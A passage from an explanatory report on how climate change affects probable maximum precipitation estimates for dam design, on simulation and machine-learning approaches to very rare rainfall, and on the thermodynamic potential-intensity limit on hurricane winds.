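
These increases are no larger than some revisions unrelated to climate. For example, an analyst's decision about where the Smethport storm could occur can change the estimate more than a century of warming does.

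#### From rainfall to overtopping

In *The impact of climate change on dam overtopping floods in Australia*, Ho, O'Shea and colleagues (2025) worked out what such increases would mean for 18 large dams. They started from the climate of 1961–1990 and raised rainfall by 8% per degree of warming for storms of 24 hours or longer, and by slightly more for storms of 12 or 18 hours. They also allowed for drier soils, which absorb more rain, and for changes in when the heaviest rain falls during a storm. They simulated 20,000 floods for each dam at each level of warming.

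With 4°C of warming, a flood high enough to overtop a dam became 2.4 to 17 times as likely, with a median of 5.5. With 1°C, which the world has already passed, such a flood became up to 2.2 times as likely. Drier soils offset part of the increase in many of the smaller southern catchments, but the extra rain had the larger effect at every dam.

Ho and colleagues assumed that rainfall will increase by 8% per degree of warming, so their study is not independent evidence for that rate. They also assumed that every reservoir was full at the start of the storm. Warming may leave reservoirs lower before a storm, and a study of a dam in northern Spain found that overtopping could become less likely by 2040 under moderate emissions.

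### How much did warming add to Hurricane Harvey?

Soon after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, two groups estimated how much of its rain was due to warming. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues looked at the highest three-day total at a long-term weather station, about 1,043 mm. Using gauge records from the northern Gulf coast from 1880 to 2017, they estimated that warming had increased the rainfall in such an event by roughly 20% and made it four times as likely, shortening its return period from about 36,000 years to about 9,000. One of their two climate models gave a similar increase in rainfall, and the other gave half as much.

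Risser and Wehner estimated that warming had increased the rainfall by 20 to 40% and made it about 10 times as likely. They analysed the storm's average rainfall over areas of 33,000 and 105,000 square kilometres, using only gauge data from 1950 onwards. The National Academies committee points out that any other starting year would have given a smaller increase. The two estimates therefore differ partly because they measure different quantities and partly because their data start in different years.

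The world had warmed by roughly 1°C by 2017, so moisture alone would account for an increase of about 7%. The larger estimates could mean that warming also strengthens such storms, but a trend in gauge records can include natural variation. A study of heavy one-day rainfall in western Germany found a similar gap, with a 1,000-year rainfall increasing by 22% in observations and 5% in climate models.

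### What regulators have done

The World Meteorological Organization's manual has a chapter on climate change, although its definition of PMP excludes long-term trends. The chapter summarizes the 2009 Australian study that found little change, and it does not recommend raising PMP estimates. As of March 2024, Wasko and colleagues knew of no agency producing PMP estimates that had issued factors for adjusting them to a future climate.

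Since 2020, Colorado's dam regulator has required engineers to multiply design rainfall by 1.07 to allow for extra moisture by 2070. This is easy to apply, but it covers only 1°C of further warming if moisture increases by 7% per degree.

Australia went further in August 2024, when it revised the climate chapter of *Australian Rainfall and Runoff*. The old chapter recommended a uniform increase of 5% per degree. The new factors depend on the storm's duration, and Wasko, in *Climate Change updates to ARR*, gives them with their likely ranges:

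| Storm duration | Central increase per °C | Likely range per °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or less | 15% | 7–28% |
| 24 hours or more | 8% | 2–15% |

Engineers interpolate for durations in between. The factors apply to all design rainfalls up to and including the PMP. For a 24-hour PMP of 600 mm, 3°C of warming gives a central value of 756 mm, with a likely range of 637 to 913 mm.

These ranges come from expert judgement. Several of the review's authors separately weighed the studies, each choosing a best estimate and a range with a 66% chance of containing the true value, and then agreed on common figures. They didn't find enough evidence to vary the rate by region or by how rare the storm is, so engineers use the same percentage for a fairly common rainfall and for the PMP. If rarer rainfall does increase faster, the central factor for PMP is too low.

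Engineers also have to adjust old estimates to the present climate before considering the future. Rory Nathan explains in the Australian Water School's *QA Report Climate change updates to ARR* that the old PMP procedures remain valid but their results need to be raised to match current temperatures. An official presentation from October 2025, *Climate change impacts on flooding*, describes this as a change from "may be considered" to "must be considered". But the guide is not mandatory, according to the Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water's *Update to the Climate Change Considerations chapter in Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, and it leaves the choice of emissions scenario to the user and to state rules.

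In the United States, the National Academies committee recommended Clausius–Clapeyron scaling as the simplest adjustment. It called ignoring climate change "dangerously contrary to the evidence". Koszuta (2025) describes a project that reruns simulated storms in a warmer climate to improve older federal estimates.

### A maximum for one climate

Even a perfectly calculated physical maximum would apply only to a particular climate. Suppose daily rainfall at the invented gauge has a bounded tail, with ξ = −0.1 and an upper limit of 260 mm. If 3°C of warming raises every depth by 7% per degree, the limit rises to about 319 mm. Rainfall above 260 mm, previously impossible, would then have about a 1 in 1.7 million chance each year.

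Less extreme depths change much more. The table shows what happens to the gauge's old million-year rainfall under each kind of tail:

| Tail | Old million-year depth (mm) | Its return period after 3°C (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.1) | 210 | 3,400 |
| Light (ξ = 0) | 336 | 46,000 |
| Heavy (ξ = +0.1) | 656 | 194,000 |

Warming has the largest effect on the bounded tail because its rarest depths lie close together, so a modest increase in rainfall makes a given extreme depth far more likely. Engineers who think rainfall has a nearby upper limit therefore have more reason to worry about climate change than those who don't.

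Old records make this harder to correct. The storms at D'Hanis, Smethport and Holt, which still matter to American estimates, date from 1935 to 1947. An analyst can update the moisture by combining their rainfall with today's higher dew points. But the storms' power still comes from the older climate, and analysts can't tell from adjusted dew points whether warming has made updrafts stronger. A 100-year dew point calculated from a century of readings has a similar flaw, since many of those readings come from cooler decades.

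A maximum that depends on the climate can still be useful if engineers state which climate they mean, as the 2024 definition would require. A new dam may stand for a century, and the climate over that time depends partly on future emissions, which engineers can't predict from a storm catalogue. The designer therefore has to choose a level of warming as well as a storm. If the PMP rises 7% per degree, a PMP of 600 mm becomes 687 mm with 2°C of warming and 786 mm with 4°C.

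## Can simulated storms replace the storm catalogue?

Weather models can already replace some of the judgements in the traditional method, such as where else a storm could have occurred. Some researchers use a model to rebuild a real storm and look for the version that drops the most rain on a chosen basin. Others simulate thousands of years of weather and estimate very rare rainfall amounts from the results. But nobody has shown that the models produce PMP-sized storms as often as the real atmosphere does.

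### Rebuilding a storm and making it worse

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move through it. A regional model covers only part of the globe, so researchers must supply the state of the atmosphere at the start and of the air that later enters through the sides. They usually take both from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a global model. They check that the simulated storm drops roughly the right amount of rain in the right places, then change the inputs and run the model again.

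Mathieu Mure-Ravaud of the University of California, Davis, reviews this work in *On Using Medium-Range Ensemble Forecasts for Storm Transposition of Synoptic-Scale Systems*. The most widely used method comes from Ohara and colleagues (2011), who designed it for atmospheric rivers, the long, narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the heavy rain on the American West Coast. They shifted the model's starting and boundary fields so that the storm struck the target basin, and raised the relative humidity at the boundaries to 100%. This serves the same purpose as transposition and moisture maximization, but the model recalculates the rain to account for the mountains in the storm's new path.

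Toride and colleagues (2019) found that saturated boundaries do not always give the most rain over a basin, possibly because moister air drops more of its rain before reaching it. They concluded that researchers should try different amounts of moisture and keep whichever produces the most rain. Researchers can't detect this effect with the traditional method, because it assumes that more moisture always means more rain.

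The results seem fairly insensitive to model details. Tarouilly and colleagues (2023) varied how their model represented processes such as cloud formation and added random disturbances, and the maximized 72-hour rainfall over a California basin varied by only about ±7%. However, every run simulated the same storm, and Mure-Ravaud points out that a regional model's boundaries tightly limit how differently a large weather system can develop. The ±7% therefore excludes most of the uncertainty about which storms could strike the basin.

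Shifting the fields also makes them physically inconsistent. Wind is stronger over the sea than over land, so moving the whole pattern north can put ocean winds over a forest. Toride and colleagues limited their shifts to 1° of longitude and 5° of latitude, but those limits are arbitrary, and some basins lie beyond them.

### Searching old forecasts for a different storm

Mure-Ravaud avoids large shifts by relying on small differences in the atmosphere, which grow over several days into quite different weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issues 51 forecasts at a time, 50 of them with slightly altered starting conditions and model physics. Most of these forecasts turn out wrong, but each describes weather that could plausibly have followed.

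He started from a series of six atmospheric rivers that reached the West Coast in late October 2021. The strongest, on 24–25 October, was the most intense October atmospheric river to hit the San Francisco Bay Area in four decades. He took the 51 archived forecasts issued at each of 43 times between 7 and 22 October, which gave him 2,193 versions of the series. He left out later forecasts because they were too close to what actually happened.

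He then looked for the version that dropped the most rain in 24 hours on each of two basins north of the worst-hit area, the Willamette in Oregon (about 6° of latitude away) and the Nass in British Columbia (about 16° away). Both versions came from the forecasts issued at midnight on 17 October. In the Willamette version, a strong atmospheric river reached Oregon on 28 October, while in the Nass version a very intense one hit British Columbia at about the same time.

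The global forecasts had underestimated the heaviest rain, so he reran both versions in a regional model with a 4 km grid. Finally, he nudged the starting and boundary fields by up to half a degree in each direction and kept the wettest result:

| Basin | Before the nudge (mm in 24 hours) | After the nudge (mm in 24 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Willamette | 104 | 119 |
| Nass | 90 | 98 |

Neither figure is a PMP, because both come from one series of storms and he did not add any moisture.

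This method has advantages over moving a rainfall pattern across a map. It needs no correction factors for terrain or moisture, and atmospheric physics moves the storm most of the distance. It also gives evidence about where a storm can go. If none of the simulated versions reaches a basin, the analyst has a reason not to move the storm there, which is a better basis for the decision than a line meteorologists drew along the Appalachians.

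However, a storm may still be able to reach a basin even if none of its simulated versions does. The area the versions cover grows as researchers add more of them, and for these atmospheric rivers Mure-Ravaud found no clear outer edge. The largest rainfall also depends on the number of versions, much as Hershfield's highest K depended on how many records he had.

The permitted range of nudges and the end date of the search are also arbitrary. The nudges that produced the most rain lay on the edge of that range for the Willamette and in a corner of it for the Nass, so a wider range might have given more rain. The search ended on 30 October, when another atmospheric river was about to make landfall in both chosen versions.

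Some weather models can also calculate which small changes in starting conditions would produce a chosen outcome. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used one to look for changes that would make Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, turn west into the United States as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. The resulting storm was considerably more intense than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. This method finds dangerous storms efficiently, but it doesn't give their probability.

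### Simulating thousands of years

The National Academies committee recommends giving up the search for a maximum. In its long-term plan, researchers would repeatedly run models with grids of a few kilometres or less, starting each run from slightly different conditions, to produce a very long record of simulated weather. They would then estimate the rainfall with a chosen annual exceedance probability (AEP), such as 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. The model's physics would determine how often storms struck each basin, so researchers would not need to transpose them.

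Counting storms would take far too long, because researchers would have to simulate about 10 million years to see ten rainfalls with an AEP of 10⁻⁶ at one place. They can simulate far fewer years if they fit an extreme value distribution to the largest simulated rainfalls and extrapolate.

The table below shows how many years the invented gauge from earlier sections would need if analysts use every rainfall above the 10-year depth and want a standard error of at most 12.5%. This is the committee's illustrative target, and it gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±25%.

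| Tail | Years for the 10⁻⁵ depth | Years for the 10⁻⁶ depth | Years for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.1) | 1,100 | 1,900 | 15,500 |
| Light (ξ = 0) | 3,600 | 7,100 | No maximum |
| Heavy (ξ = +0.1) | 9,400 | 19,300 | No maximum |

Even where a maximum exists, estimating it requires about eight times as many years of data as estimating the million-year depth. This is a practical argument for the committee's new definition of PMP.

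These figures cover only sampling error. They assume that the fitted curve still holds far beyond the simulated storms and that the model is right. Suppose rainfall at the gauge has a light tail and a true million-year depth of 336 mm, but the model makes all heavy rain 15% too light. Its estimate will centre on 286 mm. With 7,100 simulated years, the confidence interval runs from about 214 to 357 mm and includes the true value. With 100 times as many years, it narrows to about 279 to 293 mm and excludes it. The extra years reduce the sampling error but not the model's bias, so the estimated million-year depth is still centred on 286 mm, an amount that really falls about once in 80,000 years.

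The committee says bias of this kind is much harder to quantify than sampling error. Researchers can compare several models, but the comparison won't reveal a flaw that all the models share. They can also compare a model with recent observations, but only for storms common enough to have occurred. Bytheway and Mahoney did this for six rainfall datasets in a 2026 paper summarized in NOAA's *Project Accomplishments*. One dataset, a simulation of the United States on a 4 km grid, captured the overall pattern of extreme rain fairly well but put the rain from many individual storms in the wrong places. Such location errors matter less for estimating probabilities than for reconstructing a particular storm.

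### Cheap weather from machine learning

Simulating thousands of years on a fine grid takes enormous computing power. An emulator is a machine-learning model that imitates a weather model or a reanalysis using a small fraction of that power. The National Academies committee suggested in 2024 that emulators might eventually enlarge these simulations, and two statisticians soon tried it.

In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) used an emulator called ACE2 to generate 10,560 years of weather, which took the equivalent of about 18 days on a single graphics processor. As they simulated more years, the wettest simulated day at most places in the United States came to exceed any day in the 83-year reanalysis on which the emulator is based. For rainfall with a probability as low as 10⁻⁶, the standard error was generally below 15%,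 except where the tail of the rainfall distribution was heaviest.

They also found that the shape parameter was negative at 56% of places, which implies a finite maximum. Rain gauge records mostly give positive values, which imply no maximum. The researchers' estimates of the parameter fell as they raised the threshold to keep only the most extreme days, so the positive values from gauges may come partly from including too much moderately heavy rain. Curves fitted to annual maxima, the usual choice, gave 1,000-year and 10,000-year depths well above those from counting the simulated storms directly. An earlier study of 1,750 years simulated by a regional climate model had found the same pattern.

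This weakens the statistical case for heavy tails, but it doesn't establish a maximum. Paciorek and Cooley acknowledge that the emulator's tail may be lighter than the real one, and did not test whether ACE2 is accurate enough for this purpose. Its grid squares are about 100 km across, which smooths out the most intense rain. Half of American high-hazard dams have catchments hundreds of times smaller than one square.

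Newer emulators produce much finer detail. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes one that imitates a global model with a 3 km grid, using less than a three-hundredth of the computation. It closely matches that model's rainfall up to the 99.9999th percentile, the level that one value in a million exceeds. A place with one value a day would exceed that level about once in 2,700 years, so it is less rare than it sounds. The match is also with another model, whose errors the emulator will tend to copy.

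Some of those errors can be corrected. Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, trained an emulator on a coarse climate model and then briefly retrained it on data for 1950–2015. They tested this approach using a more detailed model as a stand-in for the real world. The retrained emulator matched the detailed model's extreme rainfall over land, even in a climate more than 3°C warmer than the one in the retraining data. However, its geographical pattern of change still came mostly from the coarse model.

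### Can an emulator exceed its training data?

An emulator can easily produce more rainfall than any storm in its training data, but that amount may not be physically possible. Bouabid and colleagues found that their emulator occasionally did this, and they attribute the excessive rainfall to the machine-learning method, not to the weather. The new records in Paciorek and Cooley's simulation therefore need checking before anyone treats them as evidence about real storms.

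The clearest experiments withhold strong storms from a model's training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which a model trained without any category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones could not forecast category 5 cyclones. When researchers removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

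Sun and colleagues then studied the April 2024 storm in Dubai, which dropped 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The training data's highest value for that area was 33 mm, yet two AI weather models predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. When the researchers retrained one of the models with rain from similar storms outside Dubai capped at 30 mm, its forecast fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well.

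The model had in effect learned to transpose storms. This is useful for PMP because estimates for a basin with no great storm on record can draw on storms from other basins, but the model still depends on what is in the record. It also underestimated the largest storms, predicting only 30 to 60 mm for five that dropped 90 to 100 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm of 126 mm.

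In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness for heat, cold and wind. The AI models they tested predicted ordinary weather very well but underestimated record-breaking events, and the error was larger when an event broke the record by more. A conventional physics-based model did better on these events. The researchers did not test rainfall, and all their AI models issue a single best forecast, which tends to smooth out extremes.

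Models that generate a range of outcomes may do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three of them on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the versions designed for operational use improved on conventional forecasts in several respects. This is encouraging, but the study did not test models trained without the strongest storms.

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for rainfall in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They trained a model on a decade of storms in southeast Texas but withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the first rain of each withheld storm and had it generate extreme continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its peak intensity.

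This is the best evidence here that a model can go beyond its training storms, but the researchers had asked for an extreme storm, so the result can't be used to estimate how often one would occur. The model also tends to make storms too long and too wet. When started from one hour of Harvey's rain, it produced a median 24-hour total of 268 mm for two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues say the model's storm frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities, and a PMP defined by its AEP depends on those frequencies.

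### The American programme

The US government has begun to pay for this transition with money from a 2021 infrastructure law, and the PRECIP Act of 2022 directed NOAA to modernize the national PMP estimates. The National Academies committee expected improvements to the traditional method within about six years of its 2024 report and the fully model-based method within 10 to 15 years. The estimates that NOAA hopes to issue by 2030 will therefore probably still depend heavily on catalogued storms.

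Before NOAA relies on models, the committee wants it to run a Model Evaluation Project. Researchers would first simulate individual historical storms, then continuous periods of years or decades, and compare both with radar and gauge measurements. A model would have to produce extreme rain from each type of storm about as often as it occurs in reality, and for the right physical reasons.

These tests need a good storm catalogue. NOAA's *Learning from the past* describes an online library that opened with ten storms from 2017 to 2024, including Harvey and Ida. Researchers will use it to check new models. *Project Updates* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the library held 40 storms by October 2026, the earliest from 1996. The Army Corps of Engineers is separately digitizing far more, including about 1,190 storms from the older federal PMP reports. Mahoney, who leads the NOAA project, expects the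 project's first multi-decade, kilometre-scale simulation to finish by early to mid 2027.

It is unclear who will pay for the rest. NOAA expected the infrastructure money to last only until September 2026, and in December 2025 Mahoney did not know what would replace it. A support team paid for by the infrastructure law left the project when the 2026 fiscal year ended. The team had written the plan for a working group on the new definition of PMP, the statistics and model testing, and that plan was still a draft in October 2026.

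## Does thermodynamics limit a hurricane's wind speed?

Thermodynamics limits a hurricane's steady wind speed, though scientists can calculate the limit only approximately. A hurricane draws heat from the sea and loses energy to friction at the surface. As the wind strengthens, friction grows faster than the heat supply, so at some speed the two balance and the storm can't get stronger. Meteorologists call this speed the potential intensity. The theory applies to all tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons.

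### The storm as a heat engine

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, releases some of it at a lower temperature and turns the rest into motion. In a hurricane, air spirals inward over the sea and gains heat, mostly through evaporation. The air rises in the eyewall, the ring of cloud around the calm eye, and flows outward near the top of the storm, usually 12 to 18 km up. There it loses heat to space, and it eventually sinks far from the centre.

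*The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021) dates the first estimate of a hurricane's maximum wind to 1951. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, gave the theory its modern form in 1986 by treating the storm as a Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine possible. The share of heat that such an engine turns into motion depends only on the two temperatures:

efficiency = (Ts − To) ÷ Ts

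Ts is the sea surface temperature and To is the temperature of the air flowing out at the top of the storm, both in kelvins. If Ts is 302 K (29°C) and To is 200 K (−73°C), the efficiency is 0.34.

The next step is to write down how much heat enters the storm and how much energy friction removes, for each square metre of sea under the strongest winds:

heat from the sea = ρ · Ck · V · (k* − k)

friction loss = ρ · CD · V³

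V is the wind speed near the surface and ρ is the density of the air. The enthalpy, k, is the air's heat content per kilogram, including the heat stored in its water vapour. It would equal k* if the air were saturated at the temperature of the sea surface, so k* − k measures how much more heat the air can take up. The coefficient Ck measures how readily heat and vapour pass from the sea into the air, and the coefficient CD measures how strongly the sea surface slows the wind.

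Friction turns the wind's energy back into heat, which the storm can use again. In a steady storm, the engine produces exactly as much wind energy as friction removes:

friction loss = efficiency × (heat from the sea + friction loss)

Solving for the friction loss gives (Ts − To)/To times the heat from the sea, so the recycled heat simply replaces Ts with To in the denominator. Putting in the two expressions above and cancelling ρ and V leaves the formula for potential intensity:

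V² = (Ck/CD) · ((Ts − To)/To) · (k* − k)

Suppose Ck/CD is 0.9 and the enthalpy difference is 14 kJ per kilogram, with the same temperatures as before. Then V² = 0.9 × 0.51 × 14,000 = 6,426, and V is about 80 metres per second (180 mph). Without the recycled heat, V would be 65 metres per second.

The table shows why the storm settles at that speed. It gives the power the storm gains from the sea's heat and the net power it loses to friction, each as a percentage of its value at 80 m/s.

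| Wind (m/s) | Power from the sea's heat | Net loss to friction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 13 |
| 60 | 75 | 42 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 125 | 195 |

The storm can strengthen below 80 m/s because it gains energy faster than it loses it, but at 100 m/s its losses would far exceed its gains.

### What the limit covers

Potential intensity limits the steady wind in a mature storm that is symmetric about its centre. That wind is fairly close to the "sustained wind" American forecasters report, a one-minute average at a height of 10 metres. Gusts can be much faster. Hurricane Melissa's sustained wind peaked at 85 m/s in October 2025, but an instrument dropped into the storm measured a gust of 113 m/s, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane Melissa's 252-mph Gust Sets New Wind Record*.

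The formula also has no term for the storm's size, which strongly affects rainfall and storm surge, the seawater that the wind pushes ashore. In *The potential intensity and potential sizes of tropical cyclones under climate change*, Simon Thomas examines a separate theoretical limit on size, under which a weaker storm can grow larger than a stronger one in the same conditions. A storm far below its potential intensity can therefore still be very dangerous.

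In hurricanes, water kills far more people than wind does. Wehner and Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, cite a study of American deaths from tropical cyclones in which storm surge caused 49%, flooding from rain 27% and wind 8%.

Damage depends on what is in the storm's path, but it also rises steeply with wind speed, so a small error in the wind limit can cause a large error in the estimate of the worst damage. In *How strong can a hurricane get in a warming world?*, the meteorologist Jeff Masters cites a NOAA estimate that an increase from 80 to 96 m/s raises the potential damage about fourfold.

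### How close do real storms come?

In *A Statistical Analysis of Tropical Cyclone Intensity*, Emanuel (2000) tested the theory on 56 storms in the Atlantic and 73 in the western North Pacific. All had reached hurricane strength and then weakened for reasons other than moving over land or colder water. He divided each storm's highest wind speed by the average potential intensity for that place and time of year.

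The hurricanes' peak intensities were spread almost evenly between hurricane strength and the limit, so a hurricane was about as likely to peak at 65% of its potential intensity as at 85%. The best-fitting straight line through the data reached zero at about 90% of the calculated limit, which suggested to Emanuel that his calculated values were about 10% too high.

Suppose hurricanes are equally likely to peak at any speed between 33 m/s, the minimum for a hurricane, and a limit of 80 m/s. The strongest of 50 storms will then come within 1 m/s of the limit on average, so a few decades of such storms would reveal it. This even spread up to a limit corresponds to a shape parameter of −1, whereas records from most rain gauges give a positive value.

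Wing, Sobel and Camargo (2007) point out, however, that Emanuel either excluded storms that exceeded their potential intensity or modified their peak winds. The even spread is therefore good evidence that hurricanes approach the limit, but weaker evidence that they don't exceed it.

Most storms stay well below the thermodynamic limit. Some reach land or cold water first, and others stir up cold water from below. Wind shear, a change in the wind with height, can bring dry air into the storm's core. *Tropical cyclone genesis potential using a ventilated potential intensity* (2024) describes this dry air as "anti-fuel" and calculates a reduced maximum wind speed that accounts for it. The standard formula doesn't include shear or the storm's cooling of the sea.

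The theory also describes a steady balance that most real hurricanes approach only briefly, if at all. In Emanuel's sample, the average storm strengthened by about 12 m/s a day, reached a sharp peak and then weakened by about 8 m/s a day, even over warm water. Storms in simple simulations, by contrast, stay near their maximum.

The table gives four of the strongest recent storms.

| Storm | Peak sustained wind (m/s) | Calculated limit (m/s) |
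|---|---|---|
| Haiyan, 2013 | 87 | About 89, typical for the western Pacific |
| Patricia, 2015 | 95 | Slightly below the observed wind |
| Irma, 2017 | 83 | About 80, typical for the Atlantic in September |
| Melissa, 2025 | 85 | 88 to 89 |

National Geographic gives Haiyan's wind speed. The limits for the first three storms come from *How strong can a hurricane get?* (Judt, 2017), which gives no figure for Patricia's limit. Masters gives the two figures for Melissa.

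Melissa reached about 95% of its limit just before it struck Jamaica. The National Hurricane Center's final report put its peak wind at 85 m/s (The Watchers, *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane*, 2026). The storm came this close to its limit despite some wind shear and a very slow forward speed, which let cooler water well up beneath it. Masters estimates that it could have reached 96 m/s in ideal conditions over the warmer water of mid-September.

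Irma's winds appear to have exceeded the limit, but by too little to mean much. Official records give wind speeds in steps of 5 knots (about 2.6 m/s), and the limit is based on typical conditions in the region.

Patricia is harder to explain away, although nobody measured its peak directly. An Air Force plane found sustained winds of about 93 m/s roughly six hours before the estimated peak (Rogers, Aberson and colleagues, 2017, *Rewriting the Tropical Record Books*). The National Hurricane Center estimated the peak at 95 m/s, partly from satellite images.

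Whether Patricia broke the limit depends partly on which limit we use. Judt suggests that no hurricane can produce winds above about 89 m/s, based on typical conditions in the western Pacific. But Patricia formed over exceptionally warm water, near 31°C. Emanuel's maps for September, which Masters reproduces, show limits of 100 m/s or more off Mexico in the most favourable tenth of conditions. A global limit based on typical conditions will therefore be too low for the most intense storms.

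### Superintensity

Some simulated hurricanes have exceeded the original limit by far more than real ones have. *An Evaluation of Hurricane Superintensity in Axisymmetric Numerical Models* (Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel, 2019) describes how Bryan and Rotunno reduced the turbulent mixing in a simulated storm in 2009, which raised its winds from below the potential intensity to 150% of it. Persing and Montgomery had named this excess superintensity in 2003.

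Persing and Montgomery thought the extra energy came from the eye, where the air near the surface is very warm and moist. If some of that air enters the eyewall, it brings heat that the formula leaves out. Bryan and Rotunno tested this and found that heat from the eye was not the main cause.

They attributed most of the excess to unbalanced flow. The original theory limits the gradient wind, the speed at which the inward force from the storm's low pressure balances the outward tendency of the rotating air. Air rushing inward near the surface can overshoot the point of balance and briefly exceed this speed, because it spins faster as it nears the centre, like a skater pulling in her arms. In some real storms, winds have exceeded the gradient wind by as much as 10 m/s.

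When Bryan and Rotunno added a term for this overshoot, the limit fitted their simulations well. But the corrected limit is much less useful, because the new term depends on the winds inside the storm and forecasters can't calculate it in advance from the storm's surroundings.

Bryan and Rotunno also suggested that real hurricanes stay closer to the original limit because turbulence mixes fast air with slower air, which weakens the wind and brings it closer to balance.

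#### A limit for the surface wind

Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel responded with a new derivation that uses two neighbouring loops of air, one rising just inside the ring of strongest wind and the other just outside it. Subtracting one loop's energy budget from the other's leaves the budget of a thin slice of the eyewall. Only this slice has to behave like a Carnot engine, and the derivation doesn't assume that the wind is in balance. It produces the formula above, applied to the total wind at the surface.

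This limit was tested in two computer models while the mixing was reduced in steps. With strong mixing, the surface wind was about 20% below the limit. With very little mixing, it was 5% above the limit in one model and 7% above in the other, even though the peak winds had more than doubled.

This is a much smaller excess than 50%, but the test was easier because they calculated the limit from temperatures and humidity inside the simulated storm, and the limit rose as the storm strengthened. The agreement shows that the energy budget is sound, but not that a forecaster could have predicted the maximum to within 7% before the storm formed.

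Makarieva and Nefiodov (2022), in *A critical analysis of the assumptions underlying the formulation*, argue that the original derivation's assumptions conflict at the point of strongest wind. One equation requires the air there to get warmer towards the centre, while another requires it to get cooler. They conclude that the flow at that point must be faster than the gradient wind. This criticism is less damaging to the surface version because it does not assume balanced wind.

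#### Uncertain coefficients

Nobody knows Ck and CD well in extreme winds, where spray and breaking waves blur the boundary between sea and air. Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel used 0.002 for both, but they describe 0.0012 as the value of Ck generally considered most representative of intense hurricanes. Using that value for Ck alone would lower Ck/CD from 1 to 0.6 and reduce the potential intensity in the worked example from 84 to 65 m/s, well below the winds of many real storms.

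The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing places or years than for giving an exact speed. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the calculated limits are all too high or too low by the same percentage, but their relative sizes are still right.

Some storms exceed the limit for simpler reasons. A storm that moves quickly from warm water to cold can keep its old strength for a while after the local limit has dropped. A storm's forward motion also adds to the wind on one side. When Emanuel added each storm's forward speed to its limit, most of the unusually high values disappeared.

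### How warming moves the limit

A warmer sea raises potential intensity mainly by increasing the enthalpy difference, because saturated air holds more vapour at higher temperatures. In the worked example, raising Ts by one degree without changing k* − k would add only 0.5% to the wind speed. Masters cites a research estimate of 5 to 7% for the full increase per degree of sea surface warming. One degree of warming would then raise a limit of 80 m/s to about 84 to 86 m/s.

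The recent trend is consistent with this. From 1982 to 2017, potential intensity in the northern tropics from August to October rose by about 1 m/s per decade, according to another study that Masters cites. The sea surface there warmed by about 0.2°C per decade. For a limit of 80 m/s, that is an increase of roughly 6.5% per degree of warming.

Greenhouse gases may not have caused all of the recent rise. Wehner and Kossin note that in climate models, sulphate pollution almost cancelled the effect of greenhouse gases on average potential intensity in the Northern Hemisphere between 1850 and 2005. Clean air laws then reduced that pollution, which let the limit rise.

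The chance of very high potential intensity has grown faster than the average. Wehner and Kossin calculated daily potential intensity from reconstructed weather and counted how often it exceeded 86 m/s. Across the tropics and subtropics, excluding a band near the equator, such days were 2.6 times as common in 1999–2018 as in 1979–1998. They project that if the world warms to 2°C above preindustrial levels, the number of these days will double in the Gulf of Mexico and rise by about half near the Philippines.

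If hurricanes' peak winds remain evenly distributed up to their limit, raising that limit by 10% would raise them by about 10% on average. Imperial College London estimates that warming of 1.3°C raised Hurricane Melissa's winds at landfall by 7% and made a storm of that type about four times as likely. The researchers inferred these figures from changes in potential intensity, so the estimates apply the theory but don't test it independently.

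Projections of the number of extreme storms are much less certain, because they also depend on how many storms form. With about 2°C of warming, one model that Wehner and Kossin examined gives a 7% chance each year of a storm above 86 m/s somewhere in the world. Another gives roughly one such storm a year, but it already produces more of them than really occur.

#### A sixth category

American forecasters rate hurricanes by wind speed on the five-category Saffir–Simpson scale. Category 5 begins at 70 m/s and has no upper bound. Wehner and Kossin considered adding a category 6 that would begin at 86 m/s. Of the 197 category 5 storms between 1980 and 2021, five would have qualified, all in the last nine years of that period. Scientific American lists them as Haiyan, Patricia, Meranti, Goni and Surigae. Melissa would have missed the threshold by about 1 m/s.

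In *We've Already Seen Category 6 Hurricanes*, Kossin told Eos that "category 5 underestimates actual risk". Critics reply that a new wind category would draw attention to the wrong danger. Raveen Das, who manages New Zealand's Tropical Cyclone Warning Centre, told ScienceAlert that water causes the most common and widespread damage.

The critics have the better case if the scale is meant to get people out of danger. People already have reason to leave in a category 5 storm, so a sixth category would help them little, and even a slow category 1 storm may flood them. Wehner and Kossin say they are not proposing a change to the scale. Their stronger point is that extreme winds have become more likely, which matters to engineers and insurers whatever forecasters call the storms.

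### Why this limit is better founded than PMP

Potential intensity comes from an energy budget that includes the storm's main source of energy and its main loss. It doesn't depend on a catalogue of past storms, so a storm missing from the record can't make it too low. Rainfall has no comparable theory, so PMP analysts rely on the largest storms on record.

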